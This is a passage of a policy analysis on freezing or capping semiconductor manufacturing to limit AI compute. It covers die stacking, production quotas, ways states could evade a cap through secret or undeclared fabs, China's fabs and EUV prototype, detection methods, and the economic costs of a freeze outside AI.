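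A larger package wastes more parts if it fails, but data travels faster between chips inside it than between servers, so fewer chips stand idle.

Manufacturers are also starting to stack processor dies on top of one another. Huawei calls its method LogicFolding and reports that a two-layer phone processor in 2026 had 54% more transistors per unit of area and used 41% less power. These are company figures for a small chip that gives off little heat. Huawei does not expect to stack dies in an Ascend accelerator until 2030. Large accelerators give off far more heat, and a defect in either layer can ruin the stack. Using the defect density from the phone-processor example, Epoch AI calculates that only about 1% of stacks made from two 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Fabs can raise that share by testing dies before bonding them.

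A rule that limits transistors per square millimetre would therefore have to specify whether it counts one layer or the whole stack. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that Huawei's plan amounts to 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, counting the whole stack. Each layer would be much less dense, and a laboratory would not detect the increase in density by measuring the wire spacing.

New factories could raise supply further. Suppose China reached 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and used them all for accelerators like the one in the table. At a 60% yield, each wafer would provide about 22 H100-equivalents, for a total of 26 million a year, more than Nvidia's expected output for 2026. At a 25% yield, the bottom of Wang's range for 7 nm, the total would still be about 11 million. China would need far more high-bandwidth memory to use these chips. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for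 Chinese memory, Huawei would reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

The same thing could happen worldwide. If the industry increased wafer output by 20% a year for a decade, it would make six times as many wafers a year. If designers also made each chip 2.5 times as fast, the middle estimate for a frozen node, the world would add 15 times as much AI computing power each year as at the start, with no new nodes.

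### How far back a cap would have to reach

Capping fabs at 5 nm instead of 3 nm would achieve very little. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC's 3 nm process is at best about 56% denser than its predecessor and costs about 35% more, so a transistor gets only about 15% cheaper. Banning EUV altogether would send fabs back to 7 nm-class or somewhat better processes. In the example, the penalty is 1.4 times there and about six times at 28 nm. Algorithmic progress at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues use would offset even the 28 nm penalty in less than two years.

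A hundredfold penalty would require a cap near 90 nm, the technology of the mid-2000s. Nvidia's chips of that generation had about a seventieth as many transistors per square millimetre as the H100 and ran more slowly. Such a cap would also rule out the processors used in almost every phone and computer sold today.

A production quota set in H100-equivalents works at any node because it counts a chip's computing power, whether a company made the chip on an old line, in a larger package or in a new fab. Under such a quota, the 15-fold growth in the illustration above would be illegal.

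A quota would need many more inspectors than a rule about EUV. Barnett warns that tracking new AI chips would get much harder if production spread to more factories. It is already spreading in China, where Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another large foundry, on the government's orders. If the quota covered 28 nm, inspectors would have to monitor many more fabs, most of which make ordinary chips for cars, appliances and industry.

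Inspectors could not always recognise AI chips by their high-bandwidth memory, one of the two signs that Scher and colleagues suggest. Half of the accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 are 950PRs, which probably use slower memory. A quota would have to count these chips by the arithmetic they can do.

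## Secret fabs and open defiance

Breaking a cap on chip manufacturing would be profitable. Suppose a fab outside a production quota used 5,000 wafers a month to make Nvidia's B200. At the 19 chips per wafer and the margin of about $25,600 per chip estimated earlier, it would earn about $29 billion a year above production costs, enough to pay for a $20 billion factory in about eight months. If the quota pushed up chip prices, the fab would earn even more.

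A company would have trouble collecting this money because it would have to sell more than a million chips a year without any buyer reporting it. A government could keep the chips for itself. It would gain most if it expected advanced AI to bring a military or economic lead, and that lead would be larger if other countries obeyed the rules.

Governments would be less tempted to break a node freeze. In the earlier example, a training run costs 1.4 times as much on 7 nm chips as on 5 nm chips, so a government gains little by secretly moving one node ahead. It gains much more by making extra chips on a process it already has.

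### Four ways to break a cap

A government could build a secret fab, either at the leading edge or for an older process such as 28 nm. It could let a licensed fab make chips without declaring them to inspectors, or it could openly leave the agreement. In the table, the fab costs come from *We need a hardware moratorium now* and *Slowing Moore's Law*, and the power figure for an older fab comes from *Slowing Moore's Law*. The other figures are rough estimates.

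| | Secret leading-edge fab | Secret 28 nm fab | Undeclared chips from a licensed fab | Open withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 30,000 wafers a month at commercial size | The same, or a smaller line | 1,300 wafers for 50,000 accelerators | A national industry |
| Cost | $20 billion or more | About $5 billion | About $22 million for the wafers | Normal investment, plus the cost of sanctions |
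| Time to build | Three years or more, plus the time to develop EUV machines | Two to three years | None | None for existing fabs |
| Staff | Several thousand | One to three thousand | Existing staff | Existing workforce |
| Power | Probably hundreds of megawatts | About 60 megawatts | Almost no increase | No change at first |
| Water | Tens of millions of litres a day | Millions of litres a day | Almost no increase | No change at first |
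| Visibility | Construction and EUV machines are both hard to conceal | The building is easy to see but looks like an ordinary fab | Only records, deliveries and finished chips would show it | Public |

Undeclared production is by far the cheapest option. At 39 good dies per wafer, 50,000 H100s need about 1,300 wafers, which a fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month produces in little more than a day. Knaan Harpaz considers small-scale cheating irrelevant because frontier training needs clusters of more than 50,000 chips, but 50,000 chips would take only about 0.4% of that fab's annual output. Inspectors would therefore have to account for nearly every wafer, including the ones the fab throws away.

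Counterfeit electronics are a precedent for this kind of cheating. Gwern points out that counterfeits come from legitimate factories, not hidden ones. Either local officials tolerate the copying, or the factories do it during hours when they are supposed to be idle. Accelerators are harder to make this way because each also needs high-bandwidth memory, and the 50,000 H100s would need about 4 million gigabytes. Few companies make this memory, so inspectors could compare its sales with declared chip production.

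### Gwern's case against secret fabs

Gwern thought a secret competitor to the leading fabs was implausible, partly because such fabs are so large. One Intel plant, Fab 11X, has 400,000 square feet of cleanrooms, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. Intel expected to use 24,000 tons of steel reinforcement, 21,000 tons of structural steel and 10.5 million hours of labour to build another, Fab 42. The crane for its roof arrived in about 250 truckloads. A fab can contain 40 miles of pipes for ultrapure water.

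The precision of chipmaking makes a fab hard to hide or protect. Builders have to clean construction materials before using them in a cleanroom, and the equipment is sensitive to shocks and brief power failures. Gwern considered putting fabs underground. Norwegian experience with power stations suggests that this might add only about 25% to the cost, but he estimated that protection against heavy bombs could add more than 500%. A state would also have to move the excavated rock and bring in the machines, and other governments might notice both.

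A fab also relies on many outside suppliers. In July 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips. The average spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks. According to an analyst whom Gwern quotes, the industry identified plenty of substitutes within a week. A determined buyer can therefore sometimes replace a lost supplier, but replacing all of them is much harder. A single ASML EUV machine contains hundreds of thousands of parts from more than 800 suppliers, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*.

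Drug laboratories stay hidden because they are small and use simple chemistry, some of it more than a century old. Even so, Gwern notes, much of the large-scale processing of heroin and cocaine takes place in regions that cartels control. Secret weapons projects have often failed at tasks much easier than making chips. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas in the 1990s, tried to make 1,000 assault rifles of a simple design and produced only one working prototype.

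Gwern's main comparison is with nuclear weapons. In the 1940s, many people expected them to spread to almost every capable country, but by his count only eight countries had them 67 years after Hiroshima. New nuclear powers also built fairly crude bombs that did not match the most advanced American and Soviet designs. To match the pace of Moore's law, North Korea would have to double the power or number of its bombs every year or two. Gwern concluded that governments can suppress the most advanced technologies much more easily than crude ones that were advanced decades ago.

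This supports a node freeze, because a secret project would probably fail to push chip technology beyond the frontier. It helps less with enforcing a ban on dangerous AI, since a country could break the ban without the best chips. Many governments could afford a large training run even on 28 nm chips. A secret 28 nm fab would be the equivalent of a crude nuclear bomb, which several countries have managed to build.

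### The political weakness of the nuclear comparison

Readers who debated the essay with Gwern objected that he had compared technical difficulty when the main obstacle was political. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, let the five existing nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Those powers had an immediate interest in keeping the club small and enough military strength to enforce the rules. Some of the countries best able to build a bomb already had the protection of American weapons through NATO.

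A chip freeze would require the biggest sacrifice from the countries that already make the best chips. The critics therefore expected the United States, Taiwan and other producers to refuse, rather than a few rogue states to build secret fabs. If some producers did agree, the others would see a chance to take their customers. The critics compared this to climate policy, where each country pays for its own emissions cuts but every country benefits. They also doubted that the United States could force Taiwan to comply, because Taiwan might turn to China for protection.

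Gwern replied that it would be technically much harder for a country to continue Moore's law alone than to build a bomb, especially without foreign suppliers. He also argued that countries have less reason to pursue better chips than bombs, because a country that makes better chips sells most of them and the buyers get much of the benefit. This second argument has weakened since 2012, because governments now restrict who may buy AI chips, and a government that expected a large advantage from AI could keep its best chips.

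He shared some of the critics' pessimism about China. He expected its leaders to oppose anything that threatened economic growth, and large chip companies to use their money and political connections to defeat an agreement. He also thought China would see an agreement as part of an international system biased against it, and would feel entitled to develop as Western countries had. More speculatively, he suggested that people in East Asia might feel less anxious about intelligent machines. He expected many of these attitudes to change before 2040.

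In 2012 he wrote that all the leading fabs were in or near territory the United States could control. He warned that this might end if Chinese fabs caught up, which the designer of a Chinese processor expected to happen around 2031.

### Whether anyone can hide a fab

*We need a hardware moratorium now* makes the strongest claim about visibility, that "you cannot hide" a cutting-edge fab because it costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build, uses gigawatts of power and relies on ASML's EUV machines. Knaan Harpaz thinks a moratorium would be easier to verify than nuclear non-proliferation.

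The power figure is probably too high. A gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear reactor, while Gwern found fabs that used 55 to 65 megawatts. Those figures are old, and a modern fab needs more, partly because each EUV machine uses around a megawatt. Even so, a modern fab is more likely to use hundreds of megawatts than several thousand.

The conclusion holds for a commercial leading-edge fab even with the lower figure. Construction takes years and produces a large building with unusual cooling and water systems. A government that developed its own EUV machines could avoid the register of ASML's machines, but it would still have to hide the building.

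A small pilot line would be harder to find because it could fit inside an existing research centre or factory. A government that wanted chips for only one training run could also accept a low yield. If 10% of dies worked instead of 60%, the 50,000 H100s would need about 7,700 wafers. Inspectors would therefore have to look beyond fabs large enough to make a profit, although a pilot line would still need EUV machines.

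Unlike a cutting-edge fab, an older-node fab needs no EUV machines, and although its building is large, it would be one of many that make ordinary chips. Satellite images can show that a fab exists but not which chips it makes, so inspectors would have to enter it or examine its products. Knaan Harpaz's claim covers only cutting-edge fabs and does not extend to 28 nm fabs.

### What outsiders learned about China's fabs

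China's response to export controls since 2022 is the best available evidence of what a large state does when others deny it chips. It is an imperfect test of a freeze, because China had not agreed to one and often had little reason to hide its factories.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, gave the first public warning about undisclosed fabs. In August 2023, it told its members that Huawei was building a secret network of fabs to get around US sanctions, according to Business Recorder's *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023). The association said Huawei had acquired at least two plants, was building three more and was receiving about $30 billion in state support. The public learned of this only because outlets including TechNode, in *SIA raises concerns over Huawei's expanding chip facility networks in China* (2023), repeated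 a Bloomberg report on the association's presentation.

Almost two years later, in May 2025, the Financial Times compared satellite images from 2022 and April 2025 that showed three new semiconductor plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. Construction had started in 2022, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. Contractors finished two of the plants in 2024, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi*. Commercial satellites could photograph the buildings throughout this period, but outsiders needed other information to know that they mattered.

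The images also could not show who controlled the plants. The Financial Times reported that Huawei ran one of the three, which would make 7 nm phone processors and AI chips. It reported that the other two were run by SiCarrier, an equipment maker, and SwaySure, a memory company. Industry experts said Huawei supported both companies with money, staff and technology, but Huawei denied this. Sources told DIGITIMES that the plant identified as Huawei's probably belonged to SwaySure. SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei owns and operates a group of fabs and has spent more than $9 billion on tools, partly to copy them.

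This disagreement matters for any treaty that gives each company or country an allowance, because inspectors would have to establish who owns a fab and what it makes, and its owners might dispute both. In Guanlan, the buildings were visible for about three years before a newspaper identified them, and the argument about their ownership continued afterwards. Governments may have identified them sooner, so press reports only establish the latest date by which someone had noticed.

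### China's secret EUV machine

China hid its EUV project much more successfully. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that scientists in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype EUV machine about ten months earlier. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip.

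The project was part of a six-year government drive to make China self-sufficient in chips. Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. Former ASML engineers rebuilt the technology from their knowledge of the company's machines, and some worked in the laboratory under false names. Engineers also used parts from older ASML machines. The government offered foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

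Chinese officials aim to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Mirrors are the main weakness, because the team has struggled to get optics comparable to those Zeiss makes for ASML. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its customers did not sell chips made with EUV until 2019. China has the advantage of knowing that the technology works and of hiring people who helped develop it.

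In April 2025, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. The prototype already existed by then, so he either did not know about it or did not think it was close to a usable machine. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) reported that a prominent China watcher called the episode a possible "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

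News since then suggests steady work but no production machine. In October 2026, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no completion date, according to iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). In November, iXBT reported that the start-up EUVIC Optics had raised about $7 million to develop an EUV light source. Its founder said the prototype could already help inspect chips and test photoresists, neither of which requires a full lithography machine.

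The 15-watt prototype mentioned earlier, a light source from the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex, gives a better idea of how much work remains. Commercial machines need about 500 watts, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. The real gap may be larger, because Langdao appears to measure the light where it is produced, whereas ASML measures what remains after mirrors have collected it. Tom's Hardware reports that sources in early ASML machines delivered up to 11 watts in 2012. ASML took another six or seven years to reach 250 watts, introducing those sources in 2018 and 2019. At the same speed, Langdao would have a 250-watt source around 2033, and someone would still have to build the rest of the machine.

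Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China will have a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade other countries that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, thinks state-funded researchers also need to show results. These explanations are plausible for public announcements like Langdao's, but they fit the Shenzhen machine poorly because China kept it secret.

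China has moved faster on older equipment. In July 2026, it started making its own immersion DUV machines, with deliveries to major chipmakers planned for that year, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* found that China's first advanced DUV machine still depends on German optics. But Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers' share of the country's chip-making equipment market to reach 52% in 2028. Controls on older nodes would therefore weaken sooner than controls on EUV.

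### How governments would look for fabs

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list ways to monitor chip production and grade how ready each is. They give the highest grade to watching for the construction of new fabs and verifying that a fab has shut down. Restrictions on equipment and inspections of working fabs get a medium grade, which means they need significant effort before governments could use them.

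They also outline a moratorium on all new AI chips and argue that rival governments could easily verify it for themselves. Easy verification is more plausible for a complete halt than for a cap. A closed fab uses far less electricity and stops receiving deliveries, which satellites and electricity records can confirm. A capped fab runs day and night, so observers can tell very little from its power use about which process it uses or how many of its chips are accelerators.

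Each method would find different violations:

| Method | What it can find | Main weakness | Evidence from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New buildings, power connections and cooling systems | Cannot show what a fab makes or who controls it | Showed the Guanlan plants from 2022 onwards |
| Electricity records | Large industrial sites, and fabs that have stopped | Cannot separate legal from illegal production, and need honest data | None published |
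| Equipment sales | Purchases too large for a buyer's declared fabs | Miss machines that a country builds itself | Analysts estimated Huawei's purchases at over $9 billion |
| Inspections | The process in use, the number of wafers and the type of chip | Need access to the site | None under an AI agreement |
| Insiders and intelligence | Projects inside ordinary buildings, and hidden ownership | Slow and unpredictable | Revealed the EUV prototype |

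The EUV prototype is the most instructive case because it was inside a building and did not need a huge construction site. Reuters learned about it from people with knowledge of the project. A freeze would have to rely heavily on whistleblower protection, espionage and tracking of key researchers, which Barnett and colleagues list among their possible measures. Tracking people would be especially controversial. European privacy law already limits how far ASML can track its former employees, and a state that recruits them would have no reason to cooperate.

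Equipment records would also have to cover used machines. Reuters found that auctions in China were selling older ASML lithography equipment as late as October 2025. The register of EUV machines described earlier would miss these sales if it left out DUV machines or recorded only the first owner.

To find AI chips that may already be hidden, Scher and colleagues recommend combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand access to a suspicious site. The same methods would suit secret fabs. Satellite images could identify a building, equipment records could suggest that its owner had bought too many machines, and an inspection could show whether it was a fab. Refusing the inspection would not prove a state's guilt, but it would give other governments a reason to restrict its imports and increase surveillance.

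These methods would probably find a secret leading-edge commercial fab before it made many chips. They would be less reliable at finding a small line, or an older fab whose operator claims to make ordinary chips. Detecting undeclared production in a licensed fab would depend almost entirely on inspectors, since nothing outside the building would need to change.

### Can a freeze survive one large refusal?

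The effect of open defiance depends on which state refuses to take part. A freeze on EUV needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. If any of them refused, a worldwide node freeze would end immediately, because competitors of any chipmaker that kept advancing would press their governments to let them follow.

A refusal by a country without an advanced chip industry would do much less damage. The country would need foreign machines to build one, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips and chip-making inputs to states outside the agreement. The NPT has survived similar gaps in its membership. It has 191 parties, although India, Pakistan and Israel developed nuclear weapons without signing it, and North Korea did so after leaving.

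Scher and colleagues think that record is not good enough for a ban on superintelligence, because they expect a single violation to be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. A manufacturing freeze can tolerate more cheating, because an extra 28 nm fab in a small country would make computing only slightly cheaper, while one forbidden AI system might do irreversible harm. But the freeze would fail in its main purpose if the country used the fab's chips to build such a system.

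A refusal by China would be more serious, because China already has a chip industry and could leave openly. Huawei's expected output for 2026 alone, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, could support about 75 simultaneous training runs like the one in the earlier example. A freeze that China rejected could not prevent it from training large AI systems, and could only make computing more expensive for everyone who obeyed.

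Other countries could still keep the node frozen for a time. If the experts who spoke to Jo are right, China will not have a commercial EUV machine before about 2036, and members of the freeze would keep better manufacturing technology until then. If China reached volume production in the early 2030s, that lead would last only a few years. Once Chinese fabs moved past the permitted node, chipmakers elsewhere would lose customers and their governments would worry about falling behind militarily. Most of these governments would probably leave the agreement then, if not earlier.

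Sanctions might delay this. People familiar with the Shenzhen project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production. But sanctions encourage China to build its own machines, as the earlier controls did. ASML's finance chief has warned that tighter American rules would do the same, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, although ASML profits from sales to China.

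Force is an even less convincing answer. Knaan Harpaz thinks confrontation, including by military means, might be justified if China raced towards superintelligence alone. Gwern pointed out that the United States chose not to attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to stop its nuclear programme, even though that danger was much clearer than the one from AI seemed when he wrote. Attacking Chinese fabs today would also risk war with a nuclear-armed state.

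China might have good reasons to join. Knaan Harpaz argues that a country two or three generations behind should welcome a freeze because it would keep the gap at a manageable size. A node freeze would be even better for China, since it would stop the leaders while letting Chinese fabs legally catch up to the cap. Harpaz also notes that China's leaders value political control and have already regulated generative AI, and that the country has joined the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

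The same feature would make the agreement unattractive to the United States, which would give up part of its lead. China would gain from the restrictions on others while its fabs were behind, but once it reached the cap, it could leave and move ahead of countries that had stopped improving. A freeze would therefore be at greatest risk years after countries signed it, when governments might have come to trust that it worked.

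Members could reduce that risk by keeping the next node ready on small pilot lines. If China left, they could resume production quickly, which would shorten China's lead and give it less reason to leave. But any member could also use its pilot line to break the agreement, and the others would have to trust that it had not.

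## What a freeze would cost outside AI

The harm to people outside AI would depend on the kind of cap. Under a node freeze, factories could make as many phone and server chips as before, but the chips would improve more slowly, so the harm would start near zero and grow every year. A quota, a halt or a ban on new fabs could reduce the supply of chips, and buyers would find fewer of them or pay more. This would hurt most in the early years, before anyone had time to adjust.

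### Who uses which node

TSMC's accounts are the best public data because it makes chips for nearly every large designer. Processes of 7 nm and below brought in 79% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) also breaks down revenue from older processes for the last quarter of 2025.

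| Process | Share of revenue, end of 2025 | Share of revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | None reported | 8% | New phone, PC and server processors |
| 3 nm | 28% | 33% | Phone and laptop processors |
| 5 nm | 35% | 28% | AI accelerators, graphics and server chips |
| 7 nm | 14% | 10% | Cheaper phones, game consoles, networking |
| 16 to 28 nm | 12% | 21% for all processes older than 7 nm | Wireless chips, displays, car electronics |
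| 40 to 65 nm | 7% | | Controllers for cars, appliances and industry |
| 90 nm and older | 4% | | Power chips, sensors, simple medical devices |

The main buyers of chips made on new nodes are often outside AI. heise online's *Chip manufacturing* names Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and MediaTek as the probable main buyers of 3 nm chips, when Nvidia still used an improved 5 nm process for its accelerators. A cap at 5 nm at that point would have held back phones and laptops without affecting the leading AI chip.

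TSMC's quarterly breakdown of revenue by use has no separate line for AI. High-performance computing supplied 68% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results* describes this category as ranging from cheap PC processors and game-console chips to the largest accelerators. Phones supplied 21% and cars 4%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026).

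Revenue also understates the importance of older processes. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) notes that 2 nm and 3 nm processes brought in 41% of TSMC's revenue but accounted for a fairly small part of the 4.5 million wafers it shipped. TSMC's figures also exclude the output of the older fabs that many makers of car and industrial chips run themselves.

Most of these users could keep improving their products under a node freeze, because a cap on the newest node would still allow chipmakers to develop older processes. TSMC already does this for particular uses. In 2025, a 16 nm version with magnetic memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, passed the quality tests for use in cars, and a 28 nm process for phone displays entered its second year of volume production.

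### What better chips add to productivity

Economists usually measure the benefit of better chips through labour productivity, the output of an hour's work. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, divided its growth in the United States into three parts:

growth in output per hour = more equipment per hour worked + better-qualified workers + growth in multifactor productivity

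Chips contribute to productivity in two ways. Chipmakers become more efficient, which raises multifactor productivity, the extra output that firms get from the same workers and equipment. Other firms also buy more computers because computers have become cheaper.

| Percentage points a year | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All growth in output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
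| From all information technology, including software | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
| From more computers and communication equipment | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| From chipmakers' own efficiency | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The last two rows come closest to showing the growth a freeze would threaten, and they add up to 0.34 percentage points a year in the latest period. If a freeze stopped half of that, as in the middle forecast for AI accelerators, annual growth would be 0.17 points lower. Counting only half of the chipmakers' own gains gives a low estimate of 0.07 points.

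A high estimate can come from comparing two projections that Byrne and colleagues made for the following years. In their baseline, growth was 1.80% a year. In a more optimistic version, chip prices fell six percentage points a year faster, other information technology also got cheaper faster, and growth reached 2.47%. About 0.27 of the 0.67-point difference comes from an assumption that faster technical progress makes all other businesses more inventive, an effect nobody has measured well.

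Non-farm business produces roughly three quarters of a US economy of about $30 trillion, or $22.5 trillion a year. With its size held constant, the losses would be:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth lost, points a year | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Output lost in the first year | $16 billion | $38 billion | $150 billion |
| Output lost in the tenth year | $160 billion | $380 billion | $1.5 trillion |
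| Output lost in the thirtieth year | $470 billion | $1.1 trillion | $4.1 trillion |

In the middle case, the American economy would be almost three years behind after thirty years, reaching in 2059 the output it would otherwise have reached in 2056. The loss to the world would be several times larger if other countries gain as much from chips as the United States does. Chip-producing countries gain more. The table of past growth counts only efficiency gains in American factories, and the share of US output from making computers, communication equipment and chips fell by more than 70% after 2000 as production moved abroad.

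These estimates could be too high. The data end in 2012, and if transistors stopped getting cheaper after 28 nm, new nodes have added less since then. Some of the benefit of better chips also now comes through AI, and the ban on frontier systems would give up part of that even without a freeze. The economist Robert Gordon argues that information technology boosted productivity growth for only about a decade from the mid-1990s. If he is right, a freeze would do little to slow productivity growth.

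Byrne and colleagues disagree with Gordon, and much of the dispute is about how to measure chip prices. In the official US index, processor prices barely fell in 2012. In the Federal Reserve's index, which adjusts for performance, they fell by 36% a year from 2006 to 2011. Byrne and colleagues prefer an adjusted index because Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of older chips when better ones arrived. They suspected that customers were getting discounts the official figures missed, so they compared only the launch prices of new chips.

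The mid-2000s offer a partial test of what happens when hardware improves less than expected. Processors had become so hot that manufacturers stopped raising their speed much and put several cores on each chip instead. *The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023) uses this unexpected change to study firms' productivity. Software that could split its work among several cores kept getting faster, while other software did not, so the change hurt some firms more than others. A node freeze would be less disruptive in one way, because governments would announce it and software companies could prepare, but it would last much longer.

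Science would lose more than these averages suggest. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in each, and steady improvement required exponentially more of it. This correlation cannot fully separate the effect of computers from that of better methods that arrived at the same time. But if the relationship holds, each doubling of computing power improves a weather service's forecasts by about the same amount.

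If the price of compute falls by 25% a year, a weather service with a fixed budget gets about 4.2 doublings of computing power in a decade. In the middle forecast for a freeze, it gets 2.3, so its weather forecasts improve a little more than half as much. To make up the difference, it would have to spend 3.6 times as much on computing.

### The electricity bill

A freeze would also stop most of the power savings that come from smaller transistors. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. Suppose 300 of those went to computing other than AI, and that the amount of such computing grows by 20% a year. If efficiency also improved by 20% a year, its power use would stay at 300. If a freeze cut the improvement to 10% a year, it would need about 720 terawatt-hours after ten years. The extra 420, roughly what all data centres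 used in 2024, would cost about $33 billion a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

This is close to an upper limit, because people would do less computing if it cost more. Burns wants a density limit to save energy, and he is counting on that response. Whether a freeze raises or lowers total electricity use therefore depends on how much demand falls, which he does not estimate.

Phones can't draw much more power, because their batteries are small and they have no fans. A freeze would therefore mean missing features or shorter battery life. The power-hungry processors that SMIC makes for Huawei give an idea of the effect.

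### Three shortages

The car-chip shortage of 2021 began after carmakers cancelled chip orders in early 2020, when the pandemic cut sales, and foundries gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. Car sales recovered sooner than carmakers had expected, and by early 2021 assembly lines stood idle for lack of simple controllers, which often cost only a few dollars each. In September 2021, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would lose production of 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue that year, or about $27,000 per vehicle.

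A badly designed limit on production could do far more damage than the chips themselves are worth. But in the 2021 shortage, carmakers mainly lacked chips from old production lines, which a node freeze would leave running. That shortage was also sudden, whereas governments could announce a quota in advance. Advance notice would encourage customers to hoard, though, and hoarding made the 2021 shortage worse.

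The rise in memory prices in 2025 and 2026 is a better guide to what a ban on new fabs would do. Manufacturers moved capacity to the high-bandwidth and server memory that AI companies wanted, and ordinary memory became scarce. In January 2026 TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory to rise by 55 to 60% in one quarter. Samsung, which makes memory among other things, forecast in October that its quarterly operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, warned the same month that rising component prices could hurt consumer products and price-sensitive markets, NOWnews reported.

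Increases in chip prices hurt poorer buyers most. Suppose a $150 phone contains $30 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $60. If the price of memory doubles and phone makers pass on the full cost, the cheaper phone's price rises by 20% and the more expensive one's by 6%.

Memory makers can respond to today's high prices by building more factories. A ban on new fabs would prevent that, and AI companies would keep outbidding phone makers for a fixed supply of wafers. A halt limited to AI accelerators would instead free memory and leading-edge wafers for other uses, and phones might become cheaper for a few years. Lost supply is therefore a serious objection to a ban on new fabs but a weak one to such a halt.

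The Thai floods of 2011 show how long a disruption can last after the physical damage. It took two years for Backblaze's hard drive price to return to its pre-flood 4 cents a gigabyte. Under the old trend, the price would have fallen to about 2.2 cents by then, so Backblaze was still paying some 80% more than the trend implied, though mergers among drive makers probably account for part of that. The drive makers were free to rebuild, whereas firms under a quota would not be until governments changed the rules.

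### The chip industry and its home countries

TSMC spent $40.64 billion on factories and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, and it is building about 20 fabs, 13 of them in Taiwan. A node freeze would waste more or less of this investment depending mainly on where governments set the limit. A cap at 2 nm would still let many of the fabs under construction make the 3 nm and 2 nm chips planned for them, but it would block the next process, A14, which TSMC plans to mass-produce in 2028. A cap at 5 nm would ban the processes that now bring in 41% of TSMC's revenue, about $19 billion a quarter. TSMC would keep some of that revenue because some customers would go back to 5 nm, but it would have to convert back the lines it is now switching from 5 nm to 3 nm.

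A halt on accelerators would cost TSMC at most the revenue from its whole high-performance computing category, about $32 billion a quarter, and probably much less because that category includes PC and server chips. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the broker eToro, told AFP that chipmakers would quickly feel any slowdown in spending by AI companies. A ban on frontier AI would cause such a slowdown. In *AI helped save the chip industry* (2025), Rakesh Kumar, a professor of electrical engineering, argues that new manufacturing processes cost more and more while bringing smaller gains, that customers outside AI do not want to pay for them, and that advanced chipmaking could become unsustainable if AI demand disappeared. If he is right, an AI ban would slow the development of new processes even without a freeze, and a freeze would add little cost of its own.

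Kumar probably underrates the customers outside AI. Phone and laptop companies have been buying 3 nm wafers, and phones still bring in a fifth of TSMC's revenue. But these customers could hardly finance new nodes at today's pace on their own, so the freeze itself would cost less than a comparison with the present boom suggests.

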